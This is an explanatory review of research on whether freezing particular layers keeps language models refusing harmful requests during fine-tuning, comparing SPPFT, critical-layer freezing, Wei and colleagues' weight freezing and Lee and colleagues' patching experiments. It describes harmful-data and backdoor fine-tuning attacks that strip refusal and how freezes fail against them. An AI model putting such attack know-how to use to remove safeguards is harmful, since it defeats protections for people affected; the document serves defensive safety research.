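Researchers faced the same problem earlier with factual knowledge. If a model stores a fact in certain layers, editing those layers would seem the obvious way to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly.

Hase and colleagues located each fact with causal tracing, a form of the restoration test. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a university in Madrid, which made the correct answer much less likely. They then copied the clean MLP states back in, five neighbouring layers at a time. The tracing effect at layer $\ell$ is the share of the lost probability that this recovers:

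$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\ell) - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

Next, they used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in a single MLP, to make the model give a false answer, for instance that the university is in Sweden. They tried it at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

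Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

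Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. The paper's other experiments weaken this objection. Hase and colleagues tried three more editing methods and four more tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest, though still weak, when they made the editing task as similar as possible to tracing, with the same noise added to the subject.

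Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes, much like layer 4 learning −4. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where a working model carries a fact, while editing measures where a change will take effect.

The precedent doesn't settle the question for refusal, because a fact is narrow and an edit to it is small, while refusal covers many kinds of request and fine-tuning can change many layers at once. But it does show that successful restoration at a layer is not a reason to expect a special effect from freezing or training that layer.

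### What happens when the location is known

Causal tracing might be a poor way to locate facts. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models on questions and answers about invented authors. For a tenth of the questions, they let training change only a random 10% of the rows in the MLPs' output matrices, so they knew which weights had changed to produce those answers.

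They then tried to make the models forget that tenth by training either the rows that had learned the answers or an equally large random set of other rows. They compared the two using four unlearning methods, five random seeds and two measures of the balance between forgetting the target and keeping everything else. Training the rows that had learned the answers had no reliable advantage, and every p-value was above 0.3. With one method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the balance score (higher is better) was 0.619 for those rows and 0.625 for the random ones.

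The unlearning methods use only the model's final output as a training signal, which might be too little information to take advantage of the right location. So Lee, Hwang and colleagues also trained the models to match the internal MLP outputs of a copy that had never learned the target answers. Training the wrong rows could reproduce those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

In this experiment, the knowledge was confined to chosen rows by construction, yet training elsewhere removed it just as well. Five seeds could miss a small difference, and knowledge confined this way may behave differently from knowledge learned in the usual way. Still, it is hard to treat successful selective training as evidence of location unless the same training fails elsewhere.

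A newer study supports the opposite conclusion. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of two models, one with 1 billion weights and the other with 7 billion. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights available for this purpose. The details of three groups were to be forgotten and those of the other three kept.

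OracleGrad, an unlearning method, was allowed to change only the weights that held the details to be forgotten. In the smaller model, it removed email addresses about as well as SimNPO, a leading method with no such restriction, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Boglioni and colleagues also measured how well each method's changes picked out the weights that held the details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO scored 0.515 and OracleGrad 0.915. When they fine-tuned the models again on other personal data, fewer of the forgotten email addresses came back after OracleGrad than after SimNPO.

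For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, though, the two methods resisted this equally well. The methods also use different training objectives, so the difference for email addresses may not be due to location alone. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because they kept the objective the same and changed only the region.

The two studies may be compatible if location matters little for removing knowledge from a model's answers but more for keeping it from returning. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, where they edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than updating the whole model. Choosing the MLPs that look up a fact for later layers to use gave more durable edits. The old answers were harder to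 recover with multiple-choice questions, and they returned more slowly, or not at all, when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. The sets of components they compared, including randomly chosen ones, had the same number of weights.

Selective-training experiments on refusal could use the same idea. If training either of two sets of layers removes refusal, researchers could compare how easily it returns in each case. A difference would be better evidence than the loss of refusal alone that one set holds the mechanism.

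### What a convincing experiment needs

A convincing experiment starts with a model that refuses reliably and data that removes refusal when nothing is frozen. Otherwise, there is no loss of refusal for freezing to prevent. Lee and colleagues drew no conclusion about freezing OLMo-2-13B at five or ten harmful examples, because training on so few without freezing had not removed its refusal. The frozen model must also learn the new task about as well as the unfrozen one, since a freeze that prevents all learning will preserve refusal but is useless to a provider.

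The experiment also needs a matched freeze, a control that freezes the same number of layers elsewhere in the network. Freezing 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers could weaken almost any training, simply because so few layers can still change. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second version of each experiment, with equally many frozen layers at the opposite end of the network. In Yi-1.5-9B, with ten harmful examples, refusal was 5 to 13% when nothing was frozen, 85 to 93% with the chosen freeze, and 80 to 87% with the matched freeze, so most of the effect did not depend on which of the two sets of layers was frozen.

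Testing only one alternative position is a weak control, since the opposite end of the network may have peculiarities of its own. Testing several would be better, and each should get training that suits it. Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness shows why the training should suit the position. When they edited attention heads with a standard formula, the edits worked far better on the heads identified as the location of truthfulness than on random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). But the formula used the same internal measurements that had identified those heads, which gave them an unfair advantage. With the best possible edit to each set, the gap largely closed.

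A provider who wants protection from deliberate misuse has to test the freeze against someone who knows about it. In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, defences that had looked sound failed once attackers knew how they worked. In the four-layer model, fine-tuning on customer questions puts no particular pressure on layer 4 to add −4, but fine-tuning aimed at removing refusal does. A freeze that preserves refusal under ordinary data may therefore still fail against a determined attacker. If the provider is worried only about accidents, ordinary data with a few harmful examples mixed in may be a fair test, as long as nobody presents the result as protection from attackers.

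In either case, the experimenter should vary the number of harmful examples in the training data and report the number at which the freeze stops working, since a single test could fall on either side of that point. The experimenter should also count refusals, harmful answers and over-refusals separately.

The experimenter must choose the layers before the test. If they try many ranges and report the one that works best, its result may be due to luck. Li, Su and colleagues' requirement that different datasets should identify the same region also helps with this problem. One could choose the layers using one set of harmful requests and test the freeze on another.

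To support a claim about mechanism as well as protection, the experimenter should also measure the model's activations when freezing fails to preserve refusal. If copying the original model's activations into the frozen range does not restore refusal, but copying them into a later layer does, the damage lies above the frozen range. If neither restores refusal, the damage may be later still, or the copied activations may not be enough to overcome the changed weights.

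Finally, researchers could check the test on a model where they know which layers hold refusal. As in the planting experiments, they could train a simple refusal rule into a few chosen layers, then see whether freezing those layers preserves the rule better than a matched freeze does. If it doesn't, a similar result in an ordinary aligned model would be weak evidence of where its refusal is located.

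## Does freezing the located layers preserve refusal when the fine-tuning data is ordinary?

Freezing is most likely to preserve refusal when the fine-tuning data is ordinary, such as a customer's questions and answers, because nobody chose that data to remove refusal. Li, Yao and colleagues report that freezing the safety layers preserved much more refusal than full fine-tuning did. Two later studies also preserved refusal by freezing, although they chose what to freeze in quite different ways. But in an earlier experiment, Wei and colleagues froze nearly half of a model's weights, and fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples still removed almost all of its refusal.

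### How the safety-layers defence works

Li, Yao and colleagues call their defence Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, or SPPFT. In full fine-tuning, the training program measures the model's error on some examples, called the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and computes how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. This rate is the weight's gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. SPPFT sets the gradient to zero in the safety layers $S$, so the update for the weights $W_l$ of layer $l$ is, in simplified form,

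$$W_l \leftarrow W_l - \eta\, m_l\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l}, \qquad m_l = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l \in S,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

The published ranges cover 7 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 of 18 in gemma-2b-it and 5 of 32 in Phi-3-mini, so most of each network can still change when those layers are frozen. The error signal still passes backwards through the frozen layers, because training the layers below them requires it.

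SPPFT uses somewhat less computation and memory than full fine-tuning because it does not compute or store updates for the frozen layers. The abstract of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* lists this saving as an advantage, along with preserved safety and maintained task performance.

### What Li, Yao and colleagues tested

In a seminar summary of the published version of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Gahyun Baek lists four kinds of fine-tuning data: normal data; "implicit" data, which pushes a model towards compliance without openly harmful examples; backdoor data, which teaches it to behave differently when a prompt contains a particular trigger; and harmful data, which contains harmful requests with answers. Baek reports that SPPFT gave a much lower rate of harmful answers than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance.

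The study also compared SPPFT with NFFT, a baseline that freezes the safety-related "neurons" identified by Wei and colleagues. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry in a weight matrix, so NFFT freezes weights scattered across the network, while SPPFT freezes a few whole layers.

Accounts of the study differ on whether it included harmful data. Lee and colleagues write that Li, Yao and colleagues evaluated SPPFT on backdoor and ordinary instruction data. This matches the abstract of the first preprint, which mentions only "non-malicious backdoor data or normal data". The abstract of a later 2024 preprint, retitled *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, has nearly the same wording. The published abstract refers more broadly to "fine-tuning attacks", and Baek's summary explicitly lists harmful data. Most likely, Li, Yao and colleagues added the harmful-data test when they revised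 the paper for publication, and Lee and colleagues describe the earlier version.

If so, the published study includes a test close to the one Lee and colleagues ran, since the simplest attack on a known freeze is to train the remaining layers on harmful examples. Both groups could still be right, because Lee and colleagues found that freezing can work with a few harmful examples and fail with a hundred.

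The result supports the claim that freezing the located layers protects refusal when the fine-tuning data is ordinary, at least in the four models tested. It is weaker evidence that these particular layers matter, because neither comparison method freezes the same number of other layers. Full fine-tuning freezes nothing, and NFFT freezes a different kind of unit. Showing that the location matters would require Llama-2-7b-chat to keep more of its refusal with layers 6 to 14 frozen than with nine other layers frozen.

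This control is especially important with ordinary data. The loss of refusal is then a side effect that may build up from small changes in many layers, so freezing any nine of them could help preserve refusal.

### Freezing layers chosen without harmful prompts

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a comparison of this kind. The paper presents a method for finding "critical layers", where the model's internal representation changes sharply from one layer to the next. The method is called data-oblivious because it needs only the original model, not the data later used to fine-tune it.

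The search uses a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose $X$ and $Y$ hold a model's vectors for the same inputs at two layers, one input per row, after subtracting the average from each column. The linear form of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the second layer only rotates or uniformly rescales the vectors, and lower if it changes how the inputs are arranged relative to each other. Critical layers are those with low scores.

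The researchers tested freezing against backdoor fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They report that freezing the critical layers cut the attack success rate by nearly 40%. They repeated the test on Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct with a different trigger phrase, placed at the end of the prompt.

| Version of Phi-3-mini | Answers without a refusal phrase | Answers GPT judged harmful | Average harmfulness (1 to 5) |
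|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.67% | 1.7% | 1.11 |
| Nothing frozen | 79.33% | 67.7% | 3.93 |
| Non-critical layers frozen | 58.33% | 46.7% | 3.09 |
| Critical layers frozen | 24.67% | 16.3% | 1.81 |

Freezing non-critical layers lowered the rate of answers without a refusal phrase by 21 percentage points, and freezing the critical layers lowered it by almost 55. Freezing non-critical layers therefore gave about two fifths of the benefit of freezing the critical ones. The difference is evidence that the choice of layers mattered, if the researchers froze the same number in both cases. Freezing the critical layers still gave only partial protection, since GPT judged 16.3% of the answers harmful, compared with 1.7% before fine-tuning.

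It is less clear that the critical layers are related to safety. The search for them does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Spectral Insights* also finds that these layers change most during fine-tuning on a range of tasks, and that training them lowers the loss more than training non-critical layers does. Freezing them may therefore have protected refusal by making the backdoor harder to learn, in which case it could also make a customer's task harder to learn. A provider might accept that tradeoff, but the result would then be stronger evidence about where the model learns easily than about where refusal is located.

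Backdoor data also isn't ordinary, because it is designed to produce harmful answers. The result suggests that freezing can slow some deliberate attacks, but the result cannot replace a matched test on a customer's harmless data.

### Freezing a small share of components

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, tested freezing a much smaller part of the model. They propose that safety training mainly teaches an unsafe model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. Since there are only two options, they expect a few components to be enough.

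Li and Kim look for these components among neurons, which are larger than single weights but much smaller than layers. They score each neuron by its importance for safety and for ordinary usefulness, then sort the neurons into four groups: those that matter mainly for safety, those that matter mainly for usefulness, those that serve both purposes, and those that seem redundant. They report that freezing 7.5% of the model's components kept it safe while it adapted to new tasks. Their fine-tuning data included Alpaca and Dolly, the same public instruction collections that had weakened refusal in earlier experiments.

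This result is stronger evidence for protection than SPPFT's in one respect, because freezing so little of the model leaves it freer to learn. But without a comparison to freezing an arbitrary 7.5% of components, it doesn't show that the choice of components mattered.

The hypothesis itself doesn't imply that a freeze will work. Suppose the model refuses when

$$w \cdot h > b,$$

where $h$ is the vector that reaches the deciding components, and those components hold the weights $w$ and the threshold $b$. Freezing them keeps $w$ and $b$ fixed. Fine-tuning can still change the earlier components that produce $h$, so that harmful requests score below $b$ even though they still score higher than harmless ones.

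Lee and colleagues observed a shift like this after fine-tuning models on a hundred harmful examples. They kept a probe and its decision threshold fixed and applied them to the fine-tuned models. The probe still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 in all 72 tests. But in 49 of those tests, the original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. This shows that a fixed classifier can stop working when its inputs shift. Because the probe is not part of the model, it doesn't show that the model's own refusal decision failed in the same way.

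Li and Kim's positive result suggests that training on Alpaca and Dolly did not move these inputs far enough to remove refusal. Training for longer or on other data might remove it. The evidence therefore supports *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* more strongly as a description of what safety training adds than as a general argument for freezing.

### The earlier result of Wei and colleagues

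Wei and colleagues published their experiment in February 2024, before any of these defences. They wanted to know which weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat were needed for refusal, and they used the SNIP importance score to find them. They first collected the model's refusals of 420 harmful instructions. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives those refusals a high probability. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$, averaged over the examples, is

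$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\,\right].$$

This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight shrinks, and it covers only one weight at a time.

Removing the highest-scoring weights destroyed refusal in the 7B model, but it also lowered average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only a set of weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary instructions, about 3% of the total, also destroyed refusal but kept average accuracy above 0.5. The second result is much better evidence that the removed weights are necessary for refusal, because the model could still do other things after it stopped refusing.

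They also used probes to choose attention heads. Probes on more than half of the heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but removing the best of these heads damaged refusal less at the same level of ordinary accuracy. In this model, how well a head distinguished the two kinds of request was a poor guide to whether refusal depended on it.

Wei and colleagues then froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that the fine-tuned model replied to without a refusal phrase.

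| Alpaca examples | Nothing frozen | 9.61% of weights frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With 10 fine-tuning examples, freezing 48% of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 0.53 to 0.34. With 50 examples, it made no difference. Freezing 67% of the weights still left about 2.2 billion trainable, and the attack success rate after 50 examples was 0.85.

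The experiment froze more than the isolated 3% of weights. The shares in the table correspond to the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of weights inside the model's layers, which hold about 96% of all its weights. The most effective removals had taken weights from roughly the top 5% by safety score, so even the smallest freeze should have covered the weights whose removal destroyed refusal, yet it gave no protection.

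Because the weights were ranked by safety score alone, the larger freezes also included many that serve both refusal and ordinary instructions. Damage to these shared weights is therefore a less likely explanation for the failure than if Wei and colleagues had frozen only the isolated set. Such damage could still explain it, because a third of the weights could change even under the largest freeze.

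Wei and colleagues did not compare these results with those from freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights. This hardly matters at 50 and 100 examples, where freezing gave almost no protection. But at 10 examples, some or all of the improvement might have come from training fewer weights.

### Why removal could succeed where freezing failed

The importance score was designed to predict the effect of removing a weight, and fine-tuning changes weights in other ways. For small changes $\Delta W_{ij}$, the loss on the model's original refusals changes by approximately

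$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\Delta W_{ij}.$$

Removing a weight sets $\Delta W_{ij} = -W_{ij}$, so the score depends on the weight's size. Fine-tuning can change a tiny weight by much more than its own size.

Suppose weight A is 1 and has a gradient of 0.1, while weight B is 0.01 and has a gradient of 1. Their importance scores are 0.1 and 0.01, so A ranks first. If fine-tuning then raises each weight by 0.05, A adds 0.005 to the loss on refusals and B adds 0.05. Freezing only A would protect the weight whose removal would harm refusal more, but fine-tuning could still change B, which raises the loss ten times as much as an equal change to A.

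Freezing scattered weights also restricts each matrix less than the percentages suggest. An entry in a matrix's output is the product of one row of weights with the input vector $x$. Many rows in Llama-2-7B-chat have 4,096 weights. If half of them are frozen, training can still change the row's output for a given input by any amount $c$ using the other half. The smallest update that does this has length

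$$\frac{|c|}{\lVert x_{\text{free}}\rVert},$$

where $x_{\text{free}}$ contains the input entries that meet trainable weights. If those entries account for half of the squared length of $x$, the update needs to be only about 1.4 times as large as it would be with the whole row free. The real factor may be higher, because the importance score tends to favour weights that receive large inputs. But unless the freeze covers nearly all of the input, it makes the change more expensive without preventing it.

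Both points fit Wei and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning creates new pathways, since small changes elsewhere in the same matrices could cancel the effect of the frozen weights.

### What could reconcile the results

The share of weights frozen cannot explain the disagreement by itself. Layers 6 to 14 hold about 27% of the weights in Llama-2-7b-chat, and SPPFT reportedly protects the model by freezing them. Wei and colleagues froze 28.83% of the weights in the same model and saw no effect at 50 examples.

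The size of the frozen units is a more promising explanation. SPPFT fixes the whole computation inside nine layers, whereas Wei and colleagues left part of nearly every matrix free to change. Li and Kim's result fits this account if their freeze fixes whole neurons, because a neuron with no trainable weights always responds to the same input in the same way. The NFFT baseline tests the difference more directly because it applies Wei and colleagues' selection to the same data as SPPFT. But the two methods would have to freeze the same share of the model to isolate the effect of unit size.

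Differences between datasets probably explain less, because Wei and colleagues used Alpaca, as did Li and Kim, yet the two studies reached opposite results. Individual examples may still matter. Li, Li and colleagues found that some examples in ordinary datasets weaken refusal much more than others, and a sample of 50 could include an unusual number of them.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, freezing helped with 10 training examples but not with 50. Freezing may therefore only delay the loss of refusal, and a study that stopped training early enough would make it look successful. But freezing can also help when the damage is large. In the second backdoor test, almost 80% of Phi-3-mini's answers contained no refusal phrase when nothing was frozen, and freezing the critical layers reduced this to about 25%.

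Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. Wei and colleagues counted answers without refusal phrases, while Baek summarizes SPPFT's results as rates of harmful answers. In the backdoor test on Phi-3-mini, the two measures differed by 8 to 12 percentage points in the three fine-tuned versions. That is too small a difference to turn a failure like the one Wei and colleagues reported into a success, though it could be larger with other models or data.

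These explanations don't remove the need for a control that freezes the same number of layers elsewhere in the network. Lee and colleagues ran this control for all four published safety-layer ranges, but they trained on harmful examples, and freezing the published ranges did no better than freezing the control layers. With ordinary data, SPPFT's advantage over full fine-tuning could still come from freezing a sixth to a third of the network, regardless of which layers are frozen.

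## Does freezing still work when the fine-tuning data is harmful?

Harmful data is a harder test of a freeze than ordinary data, because every example trains the model to answer a request it used to refuse. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues ran this test on six aligned models and compared each freeze with a matched control. After training on a hundred harmful examples, the models refused almost nothing, with or without the freeze. With 25 examples or fewer, the freeze preserved some or most of the refusal in four of the six models.

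### Choosing the layers by patching

Lee and colleagues chose most of their frozen layers by activation patching, which copies internal states from one model into another. They gave the same harmful request to the original model and to a version that no longer refused after harmful fine-tuning. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original's, and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers then computed the first token of the answer from the copied state.

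Both models then received that token as their next input, and the experimenters overwrote the state at the same layer again. They repeated this for every token of the answer, a procedure they call lockstep patching. If they had copied the state only while the model read the request, every later token would have passed through the damaged lower layers, and a refusal might have started and then broken off.

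Let $r(\ell)$ be the share of harmful requests that the damaged model refuses when the copied state enters at layer $\ell$, and let $L$ be the last layer. Patching at $L$ hands over the original model's finished state, so $r(L)$ is the most refusal that patching can restore. The transition depth is the shallowest measured layer that restores at least half of this:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : r(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, r(L)\}.$$

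Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved up the network. In one set of three runs with damaged Llama-3.1-8B models, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests. Patching at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%, and at layer 18 on at least 90%. The transition depth was therefore 15 in all three runs. Lee and colleagues used 17 for the freeze, which was the average from an earlier set of runs.

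Copying in any foreign state might derail a harmful answer, so they also tested states from other requests. When they copied the original model's state for a harmless request, the damaged model refused at most 10% of the time at any layer. The state for a different harmful request worked about half as well as the state for the same request in the middle of the network, and equally well at layer 27. By that depth, the state seems to carry a general tendency to refuse that depends little on the particular request.

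Recovery at layer 15 shows that the upper layers of the damaged model can still turn a sound state into a refusal, even though fine-tuning has changed their weights. The important damage therefore seems to lie at or below layer 15. A possible defence would be to freeze every layer from the first up to the transition depth, which should keep the state that reaches the upper layers sound. This assumes that fine-tuning will not damage the upper layers in some new way when it can no longer change the lower ones.

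Unlike the safety layers of Li, Yao and colleagues, the region found this way starts at the first layer, and it is much larger. It depends on the attack as well as the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition depth was layer 12 after five harmful examples and about layer 17 after a hundred. All six models had a deeper transition at a hundred examples than at the smallest number that removed their refusal. To use this method, a provider would first have to damage a copy of its own model.

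### A hundred harmful examples

The six models were Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (a different aligned model built on Llama 3.1), OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Lee and colleagues used adapters to fine-tune each model on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with answers, with three runs at each size. The three runs used different random seeds, which changed the training examples, the test requests and the adapters' starting values. The training examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the test requests from AdvBench.

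They then repeated the training with the located layers frozen. In Llama-3.1-8B these were layers 0 to 17, or 18 of the 32. The matched freeze also covered 18 layers, from 14 to 31.

After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples with layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 0 to 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92 to 96% originally. The other five models refused at most 4%, each with the layers where its refusal had been located frozen. In Yi-1.5-9B, the freeze covered 40 of the 48 layers, and training the remaining eight was enough to remove refusal. The matched freezes also failed to preserve refusal in all six models.

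The failure does not depend on using adapters. Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B test with full fine-tuning, and refusal again fell to between 0 and 1%. They also used training loss (lower is better) to compare how well each version had learned the harmful examples.

| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | Refusal | Training loss | Average change per trainable matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 0.00 | 0.13–0.17 | 1.00 |
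| Layers 0–17 frozen | 0.00–0.01 | 0.14–0.16 | 1.09–1.25 |
| Layers 14–31 frozen (matched) | 0.00–0.01 | 0.39–0.42 | 1.14–1.28 |

The last column gives the size of the change relative to the version with nothing frozen. The model with layers 0 to 17 frozen learned the harmful examples as well as the unfrozen one did, and each of its trainable matrices changed a little more. The matched freeze made the examples much harder to learn, but refusal disappeared just as completely.

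The models probably didn't lose their refusal just because the frozen region was too small. In four of the six models, the region reached the transition depth of every comparable run without a freeze, and those models still lost their refusal. In the other two, OLMo-2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, it stopped one or two layers short of the transition depth of some of those runs.

The result refutes the claim that freezing this region protects refusal against this amount of harmful data. The frozen layers may still produce refusal in the original model, as in the four-layer example. When Lee and colleagues patched the models with frozen layers, they found that the transition had moved above the frozen region.

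*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that froze scattered weights and had a similar outcome. The experimenters located weights that carried the effect of a harmful fine-tuning run, froze them in the original model, and trained it on harmful data again. In the newly damaged model, they found a new set of weights that carried the harmful behaviour as strongly as the first set had.

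### The published safety layers

Lee and colleagues also tested the layer ranges that Li, Yao and colleagues had published, in the same four models and with full fine-tuning, as SPPFT prescribes. They trained each model on a hundred harmful examples. As a control, they froze an equally wide range higher in the network.

With the published ranges frozen, the models refused 0 to 19% of harmful requests, compared with more than 92% originally. The best result came from gemma-2b-it, which refused 12 to 19% with layers 6 to 11 frozen and 1 to 9% with nothing frozen. Under the control, it refused 4 to 15%, and in one of the three runs it refused more than with the published range frozen. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the control preserved more refusal than the published range did. Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of the published range from that of the control in any of the four models.

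Freezing the published ranges did not protect refusal from fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, and it had no clear advantage over freezing other layers. The lack of protection is less surprising given that all four ranges leave at least the first six layers trainable. In separate runs on the six other models, training only the first four layers removed most of the refusal.

Baek's seminar summary lists harmful data among the tests that SPPFT passed. A difference in scoring probably does not explain this, because Baek refers to the rate of harmful answers, and Llama Guard classified at least 66% of the answers as unsafe in every run with a published range of layers frozen. The number of harmful examples remains the more likely explanation.

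Results for SPPFT from a third group would help but are scarce. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite the safety layers as a motivation for their defence, which retrains two selected layers after harmful fine-tuning. They compare it with six other defences, but not with SPPFT.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

At a hundred examples, Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models when their located layers were frozen than when nothing was frozen. Lee and colleagues traced the difference to answers that Llama Guard rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, so a count of refusals misses it. The table gives the number of these answers among 300 from each model.

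| Model | Frozen layers | Safe answers without a refusal phrase, nothing frozen | The same, located layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 18 | 96 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 33 | 114 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 24 | 161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 14 | 74 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 30 | 63 |

Across the six models, these answers rose from 7% to 30% of the total. Only one of the 535 in the frozen models failed a test for incoherent or repetitive text, and their median length was 55 words. Two thirds, including the reply that called data theft "highly illegal and unethical", contained an explicit legal or ethical warning, often after restating the request.

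Freezing the matched layers produced almost none of this improvement. In the full fine-tuning test on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard rated 67 to 85% of answers unsafe with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and 96 to 98% with the matched layers frozen or with nothing frozen. So even at a hundred examples, freezing the located layers kept more answers safe than freezing other layers did. Perhaps the lower layers still mark the request as harmful, and the retrained upper layers suppress the usual opening of a refusal but not every sign of disapproval.

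Cao and colleagues saw a similar answer after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, a harmless dataset. They measured how much the model's state just before its answer resembled the state for a harmful request, on a scale where harmless requests to the original model average 0 and harmful ones average 1. The fine-tuned model still gave a stock refusal to a request about stealing personal information, which scored 0.99. It complied with a request for tools that collect email addresses, whose score had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01. The score for a third request, about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model's reply began by saying that this "is not recommended".

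The judge in that study counted the third answer as a refusal, but a search for stock phrases could easily miss it. Three chosen examples prove little, but they suggest that a model can give a warning without a stock refusal when its tendency to refuse has weakened but not disappeared. If the same is true after harmful training, counting refusals overstates how much of the original behaviour is gone.

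This does not mean that the freeze worked. Almost none of the frozen models' answers were refusals, so the counts above imply that roughly 70% of their answers were unsafe, compared with a little over 90% when nothing was frozen. With freezing, the unsafe share ranged from a little under half in OLMo-2-13B to about nine in ten in Llama-3.1-8B. A provider could not release any of these models as safe. But a study could call the freeze a partial success if it reported only the drop in unsafe answers, and would call it a complete failure if it reported only refusals.

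### Five to 25 harmful examples

With fewer harmful examples, the freeze preserved actual refusals. The number of examples needed to remove refusal without a freeze differs between models, so Lee and colleagues chose how many to use for each model. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
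| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

Refusal stayed close to its original level in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, while Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B still refused about a fifth to three fifths of requests. In all four models, freezing the located layers preserved more refusal on average than freezing the matched ones, though the advantage was modest in Qwen2.5-14B. In Yi-1.5-9B, freezing either set of layers preserved refusal. OLMo-2-13B had no valid low-dose test.

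The Llama-3.1-8B result is good evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters. Both freezes covered 18 layers, but one preserved nearly all of the refusal and the other lost most of it. Earlier tests of SPPFT lacked this comparison, although it concerns a larger region that includes the network's first layers.

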